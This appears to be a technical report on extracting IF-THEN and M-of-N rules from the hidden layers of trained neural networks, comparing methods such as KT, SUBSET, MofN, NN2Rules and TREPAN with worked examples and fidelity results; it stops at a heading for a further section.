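# Decompositional methods for interpreting the connections between a neural network's hidden layers

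## Intermediate terms, layer-by-layer rules and black-box methods

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, and people can rarely make sense of the numbers it ends up with. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik (1997) gave this as one of two reasons why people seldom used neural networks to search data for patterns. The other was slow training. Decompositional methods address the first problem by describing what a trained network's inner layers do, one layer at a time, usually in rules of the form IF these conditions hold THEN that follows. Black-box methods feed inputs to the network, record the outputs and describe how the two relate, without examining the inner layers.

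Most of this work is called rule extraction. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, systematically searched the literature and found 89 papers with 81 distinct methods, the first from 1988. Publications surged in the 1990s, then declined, and have picked up again in recent years. Their tables list about 35 decompositional methods and about two dozen black-box ones, and the rest mix the two approaches. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, with at most three hidden layers.

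### What a layered network computes

The smallest computing element of a network is the unit, also called a neuron. It receives numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. Training changes the weights and biases but not f. Many older networks use the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of −5 gives 0.007, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 5 gives 0.993.

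Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the pixels of an image or the results of a blood test. The output layer commonly has one unit per possible answer, and the network's answer is the one whose unit has the highest activation. The hidden layers are between them. Zilke explains in the master's thesis *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* that they are called hidden because nobody can observe them from the network's inputs and outputs. In the plain "feedforward" design, each unit takes its inputs from the layer just before its own.

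Rules can describe a single unit exactly if its inputs are yes-or-no values and f is a plain threshold. Craven and Shavlik give the example of a unit with five such inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. It outputs 1 when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is above zero, and 0 otherwise. One rule is IF x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅ THEN the unit is active. When those three conditions hold, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The input x₃ can only add 4, and x₄ has zero weight, so the unit is active whatever their values. The rule needs the condition on x₅ because a true x₅ can lower the sum to −3. Two further rules (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃; x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₅) complete the description.

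This simple reading no longer works when a network has hidden layers, because the effect of one input on the output can then depend on the values of all the other inputs and cannot be read from any single weight. Decompositional methods return to the simple case by treating each hidden and output unit as a small network of its own. They describe each unit with rules, then combine the rules to describe the whole network.

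### Intermediate terms and the rules between layers

Joining them requires terms that describe the hidden layers. An intermediate term is a statement about the state of a hidden layer, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". It helps to explain later layers and is itself explained in terms of earlier ones. An intermediate rule is an IF-THEN rule with such terms in its conditions, its conclusion or both.

Craven and Shavlik give an example with three hidden units, in which the output is active if any of the three is active. Hidden unit 1 is active when x₁ and x₂ are true, hidden unit 2 when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and hidden unit 3 when x₅ is true. Merging replaces each hidden unit with the rule that explains it, so the output is active when x₁ and x₂ are true, or when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, or when x₅ is true. Merging continues until only inputs and outputs remain in the rules.

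Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, a paper of 2016, supply a convenient notation. R(a→b) is the set of rules that describe layer b by means of terms on layer a. Their algorithm learns these sets with decision trees, starting at the output and working backwards, and they introduce it with a network that has a single hidden layer. A first tree yields a rule in R(hidden→output):

IF unit 2 > 0.5 AND unit 1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

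Both conditions now need explaining. For "unit 2 > 0.5" a second tree gives three rules in R(input→hidden), any one of which is enough:

- IF i₀ > 0.5 THEN unit 2 > 0.5
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = a THEN unit 2 > 0.5
- IF i₀ ≤ 0.5 AND i₁ = b THEN unit 2 > 0.5

Suppose that the tree for "unit 1 ≤ 0.6" gives two rules. Merging has to pair each of the three earlier rules with each of these two, so the one rule for class 1 becomes six. The algorithm deletes any of the six that contradict themselves, for example by requiring an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2, and trims conditions that another condition already covers. But the multiplication happens again at every further hidden layer, so merged rule sets can become enormous.

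A network with k hidden layers therefore has a chain of rule sets, R(input→h₁), R(h₁→h₂) and so on up to R(hₖ→output), and some are easier to interpret than others. Input-to-hidden rules have conditions a reader can check in the data, and only their conclusions are intermediate terms. Hidden-to-output rules conclude with a plain answer, such as a diagnosis. Hidden-to-hidden rules have intermediate terms on both sides, so nothing in them refers directly to anything outside the network. They are also the least studied. A network with one hidden layer has none, and as late as 2016 Zilke and colleagues observed that most decompositional algorithms could not handle more than one hidden layer.

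Merging the rules from each layer produces a final rule set with only input and output terms, so it has the same form as one from a black-box method. Anyone who wants to know what the hidden layers do has to keep and read the intermediate rule sets.

### The taxonomy of 1995

The word "decompositional" owes its currency to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their taxonomy compares methods by the form of the rules, the quality of the rules, the computing cost, the range of networks to which the method applies, and what they called translucency, meaning how far the method looks into the network. Later surveys, El Mekkaoui and colleagues report, mostly sort methods by translucency, which has three values:

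- Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them.
- Pedagogical methods use only the inputs and outputs.
- Eclectic methods examine the inside of the network, but the rules they produce run straight from inputs to outputs.

*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the pedagogical approach to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik, who treated rule extraction as a learning task in which a program learns rules using the network's outputs as the correct answers. The approach is called "pedagogical" because the network acts as the teacher. From here on, this report uses "black-box method" instead, which means the same thing and is clear without that history.

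The boundaries between the three categories are less firm than their names suggest. M-of-N rules hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true, and the best-known method for extracting them groups a unit's weights by size. Zilke and colleagues, in the DeepRED paper, classify this method as eclectic, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues, in their 2023 review, classify it as decompositional. They also disagree about validity interval analysis, which Thrun presented in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Zilke and colleagues count it as black-box, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues as eclectic. The technique uses the network's weights to test a candidate rule, pushing ranges of activations through the layers, but the rule itself contains no intermediate terms for hidden units. Much of the disagreement disappears when the information a method uses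 is considered separately from the terms in its explanation.

Usage of "decompositional" has since loosened. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) applies the term to any extraction method that considers the network's latent space, meaning the activations of its hidden layers. This looser sense can include methods that don't write a rule for each unit, such as those that explain a network through its weights or through quantities computed from a whole layer.

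Older papers can use "local" and "global" differently from current ones. Craven and Shavlik call rules about single units "local" and rules from inputs to outputs "global". In current usage, a local explanation covers the network's decision on one input, and a global explanation covers its behaviour in general. By the current definition, 78 of the 81 methods in the 2023 review are global, including the decompositional ones.

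### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Nearly every evaluation of extracted rules uses three measures. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand the rules, which researchers usually estimate from the size of the rule set.

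A rule set's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the network it describes. Suppose a network makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and gets 90 right. A rule set that agrees with the network on 95 patients has a fidelity of 95%, but its accuracy depends on how many of the other five it gets right. If the network is wrong about all five, the rules are right on 95 patients and are more accurate than the network. If the network is right about all five, the rules are right on only 85. A different rule set could also get 90 patients right but make its ten errors on different patients from the network. Its accuracy would equal the network's, but the two would disagree on 20 patients, so its fidelity would be 80%. Comparing accuracies would not reveal this disagreement.

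Towell and Shavlik's early paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* extracted M-of-N rules from networks that recognise two kinds of site in DNA sequences. On examples held back from training, the rules made no more errors than the networks, and in earlier tests they had made significantly fewer. Towell and Shavlik argued that extraction probably removed some overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn accidents of its training examples. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Rules that are more accurate than the network are useful to a biologist who wants good predictions, but each improvement is an error if the rules are meant to describe what the network computes.

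Fidelity measures agreement only on final answers, so errors in the rules for one layer can cancel errors in the rules for the next, and the merged set still scores well. Checking an intermediate rule directly requires comparing its conclusion with the hidden unit's actual activation on each input.

Zilke and colleagues measure comprehensibility by counting the terms in a rule set. Craven and Shavlik count how often a decision tree refers to an input feature and argue that this is a good indicator of how readable the tree is. That is plausible when the terms are things like age or blood pressure, but much less so for intermediate terms, because "unit 2 > 0.5" counts as one term even if nobody knows what unit 2 responds to.

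### Two assumptions about hidden units

According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, the classical decompositional approach assumes that each hidden and output unit can behave like a yes-or-no variable and that individual hidden units correspond to meaningful concepts in the network's subject area.

Towell and Shavlik had stated a similar pair of assumptions in the early 1990s and reported that both held in the networks they examined. Those networks were unusual because a program had translated existing biological rules into their starting weights, so most hidden units had a name and a meaning before training began. Towell and Shavlik wrote that randomly configured networks violate their method's assumptions, and networks are ordinarily trained from a random start.

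Rules can lose fidelity when a hidden unit is neither fully on nor fully off. In the earlier example, a unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias −9. If its first input comes from a hidden unit with an activation of 0.73, rounding makes x₁ true. When x₂ is also true and the other inputs are false, the rule "x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅" predicts an active unit. But the actual sum is 6 × 0.73 + 4 − 9, or about −0.6, so the unit stays off. Decision trees reduce the problem somewhat because they can split one unit's range at several points, making "above 0.5" and "above 0.8" separate terms.

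A deeper objection to assuming that single units stand for concepts is that neural networks tend to learn distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept and each unit helps represent many concepts. For example, among three hidden units in an image classifier, cats might switch on units 1 and 2, lorries units 1 and 3, and teapots units 2 and 3. The term "unit 1 is on" is then true of both cats and lorries, and no ordinary word covers the two. Rules built from such terms can still be correct, since "unit 1 is on AND unit 2 is on" identifies the cats without error. But they are hard to interpret because each condition means nothing to the reader on its own, and in a real layer the pattern may involve hundreds of units.

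Craven and Shavlik already gave distributed representation as a reason why hidden units are hard to understand. El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that the right intermediate terms for rule extraction might therefore be patterns of activity across groups of units. Recent work on language models takes a similar approach by replacing single units with learned features computed from a whole layer.

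For deep networks, however, the 2023 review recommends black-box methods. It uses four criteria from Thrun: a method should work on any architecture, place no requirements on training, give correct rules, and have an expressive and compact rule language. El Mekkaoui and colleagues concede that a black-box substitute only approximates the network and may describe it incompletely or wrongly. None of the four criteria concerns knowledge of the hidden layers, so the recommendation matters little to someone who wants to know how one layer's state depends on the layer before.

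## Rules computed from a network's weights

A unit's weights and bias determine exactly when it becomes active, so a program can compute rules for it from them without running the network on any data. The earliest decompositional methods did this for one unit at a time. Their main obstacle was the number of input combinations to check, and later methods differ mostly in how they avoid checking them all and how much exactness they lose by doing so. DeepRED and related methods instead learn their rules from recorded activations.

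### Searching for sets of inputs

Fu (1991) introduced the KT algorithm in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* and tried it on a network that used infrared sensors to detect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes KT, short for "knowledgetron", as working back from the output to the inputs one layer at a time. It looks for confirming rules, which give conditions that guarantee a unit is active, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions that guarantee it is inactive.

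A unit with five yes-or-no inputs, weights of 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 1.1 and 1.0, and a bias of −10.9 is active when the weights of its true inputs add up to more than 10.9. "x₁ AND x₂" is a confirming rule, because 6.1 + 6.0 = 12.1 and no other input can lower the total. "NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂" is a disconfirming rule, because the remaining three weights add up to only 8.0.

Towell and Shavlik wrote their own program of this type, called SUBSET, as a baseline for a better method. They describe both in Towell and Shavlik (1993), *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The simplest version tries sets of one input, then sets of two, and so on. For the unit above, no single input is enough. Three of the ten pairs are, and they give three rules:

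- IF x₁ AND x₂ THEN the unit is active
- IF x₁ AND x₃ THEN the unit is active
- IF x₂ AND x₃ THEN the unit is active

A set with only one of the first three inputs reaches at most 6.1 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 8.2, which is too low. Every larger set that works therefore contains one of the three pairs, and the program deletes it as redundant.

Each input is either in a set or out of it, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets. That is 32 for this unit, about a million for a unit with 20 inputs, and more than a billion billion for one with 60. The signs of the weights narrow the search a little. Activations of logistic units are never negative, so an input with a positive weight can only raise the unit's activation and appears in rules only as a plain condition. An input with a negative weight can only lower the activation, so it appears only with NOT.

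SUBSET uses this to split its search into two steps. It first looks for sets of positive weights whose sum exceeds the threshold. For each of these, it then looks for sets of negative weights large enough to cancel the surplus, and requires at least one input in every such set to be false. The condition "NOT x₅" in the previous section's five-input example is one such requirement.

Even a divided search can take too long, so every practical version stops early. Towell and Shavlik cite an earlier example, Saito and Nakano's 1988 program, which allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of its network's 23 outputs. SUBSET instead limits how many positive and negative sets it collects for each unit.

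Stopping the search early can make the extracted rules unsound or incomplete. Rules are sound if the network agrees with every rule whenever its conditions hold, and complete if they cover every input for which the network gives the answer in question. If SUBSET misses a positive set, no rule covers that way of activating the unit, so the rules are incomplete. Missing a negative set is worse, because a rule then lacks a condition it needs and sometimes predicts that the unit is active when it is off. Fu (1994) formally proved in *Rule generation from neural networks* that the paper's interpretation algorithm is sound.

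### M-of-N rules

The three rules for the example unit are equivalent to one condition, that at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists of rules contained many such patterns. The number of conjunctions a pattern can replace grows quickly with its size, and a single "5 of 10" rule replaces 252. Their method, MofN, looks for these rules directly. It assumes that a unit's inputs fall into groups whose members are interchangeable, so it only needs to count the true inputs in each group.

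MofN treats the example unit as follows.

1. Group similar weights. Each weight starts in a group of its own, and the program keeps joining the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {6.1, 6.0, 5.9} and {1.1, 1.0}.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average. The first three weights become 6.0 and the other two become 1.05.
3. Drop groups that never matter. The two small weights add up to 2.1. With one large weight the total is 8.1, still below 10.9, and two large weights reach 12.0 without any help. The small weights can never change the result, so the program removes them.
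4. Refit the bias. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, because averaging and dropping may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on. This unit needs no change, since any threshold between 6.0 and 12.0 has the same effect.
5. Write a weighted rule. The unit is active if 6.0 × (the number of true inputs among x₁, x₂ and x₃) is more than 10.9.
6. Remove the weights where possible. The rule becomes "IF 2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃} THEN the unit is active".

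For this unit the result is exact if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. For larger units, step 3 usually makes the result inexact. Besides the arithmetic test, the program runs the training examples through the network, switches off one group at a time, and discards any group whose removal never changes whether the unit is on. A discarded group could still matter for an input unlike the training examples. Towell and Shavlik accept that extracted rules will make errors in both directions, and say that these errors usually come from many small weights that appear in no rule but add up.

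Step 4 also addresses the problem, raised in the previous section, that hidden units are not always fully on or off. With two true inputs, the example unit's sum is 12.0 − 10.9 = 1.1, which the standard logistic function turns into an activation of only 0.75. During refitting, the program makes the function at least five times as steep, which raises the activation to at least 0.996. The rules therefore describe a slightly altered network, whose units are closer to fully on or off than those of the original.

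Some units need more than one group of inputs. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is active when 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules without weights can replace this condition. The unit is active if at least two inputs in the first group are true, if at least one in the first and two in the second are true, or if all three in the second are true. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted version.

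MofN's running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. M-of-N rules later proved useful for convolutional image classifiers too.

### Networks that began as biologists' rules

Towell and Shavlik's main tests used the networks mentioned earlier that start from biological rules, which are built by a program called KBANN. As Shavlik (1992) describes in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, KBANN turns the rules' final conclusions into output units, intermediate conclusions into hidden units with the same names, known facts into input units, and each condition of a rule into a link with a large weight. It also adds many links with weights near zero, so that training can add information missing from the rules. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

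In one task the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start reading a gene. Under the starting rules, a promoter needs "contact" and the right "conformation", or twist, of the DNA helix. Contact requires certain sequences in two regions, called minus-10 and minus-35, which lie roughly 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene. Each example covered 57 positions, with four yes-or-no inputs per position, one for each DNA base (A, C, G and T). There were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, and the starting rules were so strict that they accepted none of the 106.

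The other task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out stretches of DNA not needed to make a protein. Each example was a sequence of 60 positions containing the start of a removed stretch, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 of the 3,190 examples at random and started from 21 textbook rules, which classified 61% of the examples correctly. In both tasks, they trained networks on nine tenths of the data and tested them on the remaining tenth, so that each tenth served once as the test set. They repeated this procedure ten times.

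On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's and those of three programs that worked on the data without a network. On splice junctions, they were no more accurate than those of two of these programs, and the third could not handle the task. One of the two was C4.5, which builds decision trees from examples and had no access to the textbook rules.

SUBSET extracted much larger rule sets than MofN. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the biologists' original sets contained, with about as many conditions. When Towell and Shavlik ran MofN on a promoter network trained on all the examples, it reduced roughly 3,000 links to nine rules. They call these rules "somewhat murky", which is fair, since five of the nine still contain numerical weights. They also point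 out that biologists already use a similar format, the weight matrix, to describe such sequences.

MofN's rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction ones, compared with about 87% for SUBSET on both tasks. On splice junctions, MofN's rules matched 95% of the network's correct answers but only 31% of its mistakes. On promoters, they matched only 10% of its mistakes. The networks made few mistakes on these examples, so the 31% and 10% figures come from few cases. Still, they suggest that the rules are a poor guide to why the network goes wrong, which is often what a person examining a network most wants to know.

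Towell and Shavlik found the same thing in an artificial setting, the MONK's problems, where the correct rule is known. In these problems, a program must classify 432 imaginary figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. In one of them, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. That takes 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each, but a single rule with M-of-N terms can express it by requiring at least two of the six conditions and not at least three. Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules and retrained the networks on more and more examples. In all but one of the cases they plotted, MofN's rules classified every figure correctly with fewer examples than the network needed. The network's remaining errors came from small weights that MofN had discarded.

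### What the hidden units came to mean

The extracted promoter rules show how training changed the meaning of the named units. "Promoter" requires only minus-35 and minus-10, because the network learned to ignore conformation. One of the symbolic programs also dropped the conformation rules, and another seldom used them. Towell and Shavlik take this as evidence that the sequence outside the two contact regions matters less than biologists had proposed. A black-box method might have found that these positions had little effect on the answer, but it could not have linked the finding to a particular hidden unit or shown that the two contact units still served their original functions.

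The contact units had also become more tolerant of mismatches. Each starting rule for minus-35 required an exact match on five or six bases. After training, one of the four extracted rules for that region accepted any three of five listed bases, two added up weighted evidence, and one still required its original pattern of TTG, any base, then CA. Some rules count certain bases as evidence against the conclusion. In one minus-10 rule, a T at a particular position strongly favours the conclusion, while a C or G there rules it out. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules are tolerant because a promoter has several sites where hydrogen bonds can form with a protein, and it works if enough of those bonds form.

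Towell and Shavlik warn that named units can lose their meanings during training. If the starting rules lack a term that the task requires, training will use an existing unit to represent it, and the unit's old name becomes misleading. Shavlik reports experiments in which Towell tested how much the networks depend on their starting rules. The network did worse than an ordinary one without any rules only after Towell had made the rules 50% longer by adding superfluous conditions, or had removed 25% of the conditions.

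Hidden units without names are a harder test. In one early experiment, described in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) added five such units to the splice-junction network, with initial weights that were random and close to zero. Each unit took input from a stretch of 20 positions and fed into only one output. After training, the rules extracted by MofN showed that one unit responded to the sequence CAG immediately before the start of a removed stretch. Another responded to G, T and A immediately after a junction together with three bases further along. The conditions in these rules were fairly stable across runs. In a typical run, 14 of the 20 conditions also appeared in at least six of the nine other runs, although the runs shared most of their training data.

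These units took extra work to interpret. They did not settle near 0 or 1 as reliably as the named units, so Towell and colleagues sometimes had to steepen the units' activation functions during training. The signs of the units' weights were also arbitrary. A unit might be active when a pattern was absent and then count against the output, which gave rules full of double negatives until the researchers flipped the signs. The researchers had also chosen the limited view and the single output partly to make the units readable, so the experiment shows that training can, under favourable conditions, give an unnamed unit a meaning that rules can express.

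### Exact rules for ReLU networks

KT, SUBSET and MofN all treat a hidden unit as either on or off. This became a serious limitation once researchers began using the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes f(z) = max(0, z), where z is the unit's weighted sum. A ReLU is inactive when z is negative, but an active one can output any positive number. Knowing only that a unit is active is therefore not enough to work out what happens in the next layer.

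NN2Rules, by Lal and Mithal, replaces the on-or-off term with a formula. It divides the possible inputs into regions in which each unit's activation is either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs, and records a rule for each region along with the formula that holds there. The description stays exact from layer to layer because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

They illustrate it with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five values is an input equal to 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. There are two hidden units:

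unit 1 = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

unit 2 = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

For a yellow tomato, the sum in unit 1 is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the unit is off. For a red one, the sum is 0 if the tomato is small and 1 if it is medium or big. Unit 1 therefore has two entries: IF the colour is red THEN its activation is medium + big, and IF the colour is yellow THEN it is 0. Unit 2 has the same two entries. The network classifies a tomato as ripe when the two activations add up to at least 1. For red tomatoes the total is 2 × (medium + big), so the rules for the whole network are that only red medium and red big tomatoes are ripe.

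For a unit in the first hidden layer, NN2Rules takes the features in a fixed order and assigns values one by one until the sign of the sum is certain, whatever values the remaining features take. For a unit in a later layer, it combines compatible rules from the units below, adds their formulas, and searches again within each combination. The fixed order makes combining fast, because two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. But it also splits what could have been one short rule into many longer ones.

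Lal and Mithal tested the method on networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, trained on four public data sets. The full rule list matched the network's output on every input, as the construction guarantees. They also made a shorter list of the rules that applied to at least one training example, and compared it with TREPAN, a black-box method that fits a decision tree to the network's outputs.

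| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full list matches the network exactly, but nobody can read 12,802 rules as an explanation of nine hidden units. The short list is not guaranteed to match the network. The full list is most useful on the network's mistakes, where MofN was weakest, because it reproduces all of them. TREPAN matched the network on only 38.5% of the test cars that the network got wrong, and on between 85% and 91% of the errors in the other three data sets. The short list matched more of the errors than TREPAN did in three data sets, but far fewer on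 nursery admission (53.1% against 87.5%).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to black-box methods. Lal and Mithal used a simplified TREPAN that saw only the training examples, whereas the original also queries the network on additional inputs. NN2Rules also accepts only categorical features, so numbers such as age must be grouped into a few bins, and the set of possible inputs is finite. Running all 1,728 possible cars through the network and recording the answers would reproduce every mistake the network makes, without examining its weights. For networks of this size, the advantage of NN2Rules over such a table is that it gives a shorter description.

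NN2Rules also gives limited information about the hidden layers, because it describes every unit, however deep, directly in terms of the original inputs. It merges as it goes, so its rules don't show how a unit in the second hidden layer depends on the units in the first. The method is exact for ReLU units, but logistic units first need a step-shaped approximation.

### Networks trained to be formulas

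Another way to get exact rules is to train the network so that each unit is a logical operation to begin with. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operations are simple arithmetic:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x OR y = min(1, x + y)

When the values are exactly 0 or 1, these are the ordinary AND, OR and NOT. Values in between can give surprising results. For example, joining two half-true statements with AND produces a completely false one.

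A unit can compute these operations exactly if its activation function leaves sums between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower sums to 0 and sets higher sums to 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives x + y − 1, which is AND, and a bias of 0 gives x + y, which is OR. More generally, suppose a unit has p inputs with weight 1 and n inputs with weight −1. If its bias is 1 − p, it computes the AND of all its inputs, with NOT applied to those with negative weights. If its bias is n, it computes the OR of the same terms. When every unit meets one of these conditions, substituting formulas from the first layer upwards gives the formula for the whole network, with an exact intermediate rule for each hidden unit.

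Ordinary training produces weights such as 0.83, so the difficulty is getting them to −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compares three methods. The first uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a fast optimiser for small networks, and gradually moves the weights towards whole numbers at the end of training, but sometimes fails to reach them. The second, straight-through estimation, computes the network's answers with rounded weights but makes its small adjustments to an unrounded copy. The third adds a penalty that is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, and another that pushes weights towards 0. The second and third methods always end with whole numbers.

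Whole-number weights do not guarantee an exact reading, because the bias has to fit too. Take a unit with three inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −1. On yes-or-no inputs it is active when at least two inputs are true, the same "2 of 3" rule that MofN found in the earlier example. AND would need a bias of −2 and OR a bias of 0, so the unit is neither. Leandro's procedure then splits such a unit into a tree of two-input units whose biases add up to the original one. Candidates here include "(x OR y) AND z" and "(x AND y) OR z", each of which is wrong for one of the eight combinations of yes-or-no inputs. The first, for example, is wrong when x and y are true and z is false. The program keeps the candidate with the highest similarity score, e^(−d), where d is the average difference from the unit's output. Both candidates score about 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Splitting cannot produce the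 correct formula "(x AND y) OR ((x OR y) AND z)", because it uses each input only once and this formula uses x and y twice.

Leandro also shows how to make some units of a deeper network exact by design. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The unit that does the adding always has two inputs of weight 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an AND and a bias of 0 makes it an OR, whatever the layer has learned. The units inside the layer may still need an approximate reading. Residual connections helped on heart disease data, where the Levenberg–Marquardt version reached whole-number weights in nine of ten trials with them and in none of ten without. On breast cancer data, it failed in all ten trials even with them.

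On the third MONK's problem, after six rounds of training, this version produced the formula NOT (body shape OR jacket colour). Each name stands for a yes-or-no input. The formula classifies 97.2% of the test figures correctly. Leandro describes it as the only formula in the experiments that needed no approximation, although the units in a heart-disease formula from the same paper also meet the conditions for an exact reading.

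The heart-disease formula has two hidden units that a doctor could read. One is true to the degree that a patient has low resting blood pressure, little change on an exercise electrocardiogram, and no narrowed vessels. The other requires a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels, and a chest pain type other than "asymptomatic". The output is NOT the first AND NOT the second. For one healthy patient, the two units have values of 0.73 and 0.79, so their negations are 0.27 and 0.21. Because these add up to less than 1, the formula gives 0, which means no disease.

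Leandro reports that this formula was right for 85% of 61 test patients and found 21 of the 24 with heart disease. But the formula came from a trial of the penalty method, whose accuracy in the same paper is 60.0% in all ten of its trials on these data, which is hard to reconcile with 85%. The other two methods averaged 57.0% and 60.7%. Always answering "healthy" would have been right for 60.7% of the test patients, since 37 of the 61 were healthy.

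## What a black-box method can and cannot learn about hidden layers

TREPAN, which Lal and Mithal compared with NN2Rules, builds a tree from a network's outputs, whereas KT, MofN and NN2Rules all start from the network's weights. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN as a method that works with any network design and any kind of training.

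### How TREPAN grows a tree

An ordinary tree-learning program divides its training examples at every test, so it chooses the tests near the bottom of the tree from very few examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 435 examples, which four levels of tests would divide among 16 branches, or about 27 per branch. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and having the network classify them.

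1. Label the examples. TREPAN runs every training example through the network and replaces the correct answer with the network's answer. All the examples start at one node, the root of the tree.
2. Pick a node to expand. TREPAN scores each unfinished node as reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity here refers to those inputs alone. A node with a reach of 30% and a fidelity of 80% scores 0.06, so it comes before one with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50%, which scores 0.05.
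3. Top up the examples. If too few training examples reach the node (fewer than 1,000 in the experiments), TREPAN generates more. It draws each feature's value at random from the values in the training data, while respecting every test on the path from the root.
4. Choose a test. TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test. It adds one condition at a time and either leaves M alone or raises it by one.
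5. Check the new branches. A branch needs no further tests once the network's answers make TREPAN at least 95% confident that 95% or more of the inputs there get the same class.
6. Return to step 2, until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

Because step 3 draws each feature separately, the made-up inputs can combine values that never occur together in real data. Craven and Shavlik stop TREPAN from using a feature in more than one M-of-N test on the same path. Without this restriction, finding an input that passes all the tests could become a hard search problem.

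The TREPAN experiments used data on heart disease, votes in the US Congress, a larger set of promoters than Towell and Shavlik's, and DNA that may or may not code for proteins. Each network had at most one hidden layer. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, which learned from the correct answers without using the network.

| Data set | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, TREPAN | Fidelity, TREPAN | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
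|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, and significantly more accurate on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, although an M-of-N test takes longer to read than a single condition. The ten tests for protein coding contain 36 conditions in total.

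Fidelity was lowest on promoters, where the network was wrong on 9.4% of the test sequences, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. Since there are only two possible answers, both must have been wrong on about 3.8% of the sequences, so the tree repeated roughly 40% of the network's mistakes. By the same calculation, it repeated 83% of them on voting.

Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could equally well extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no hidden layers and classifies a new input by copying the answer of the most similar stored examples. This generality is useful, but it means that a TREPAN tree contains no information about how a network's computation is divided among its hidden layers.

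### NeuroRule, 2026

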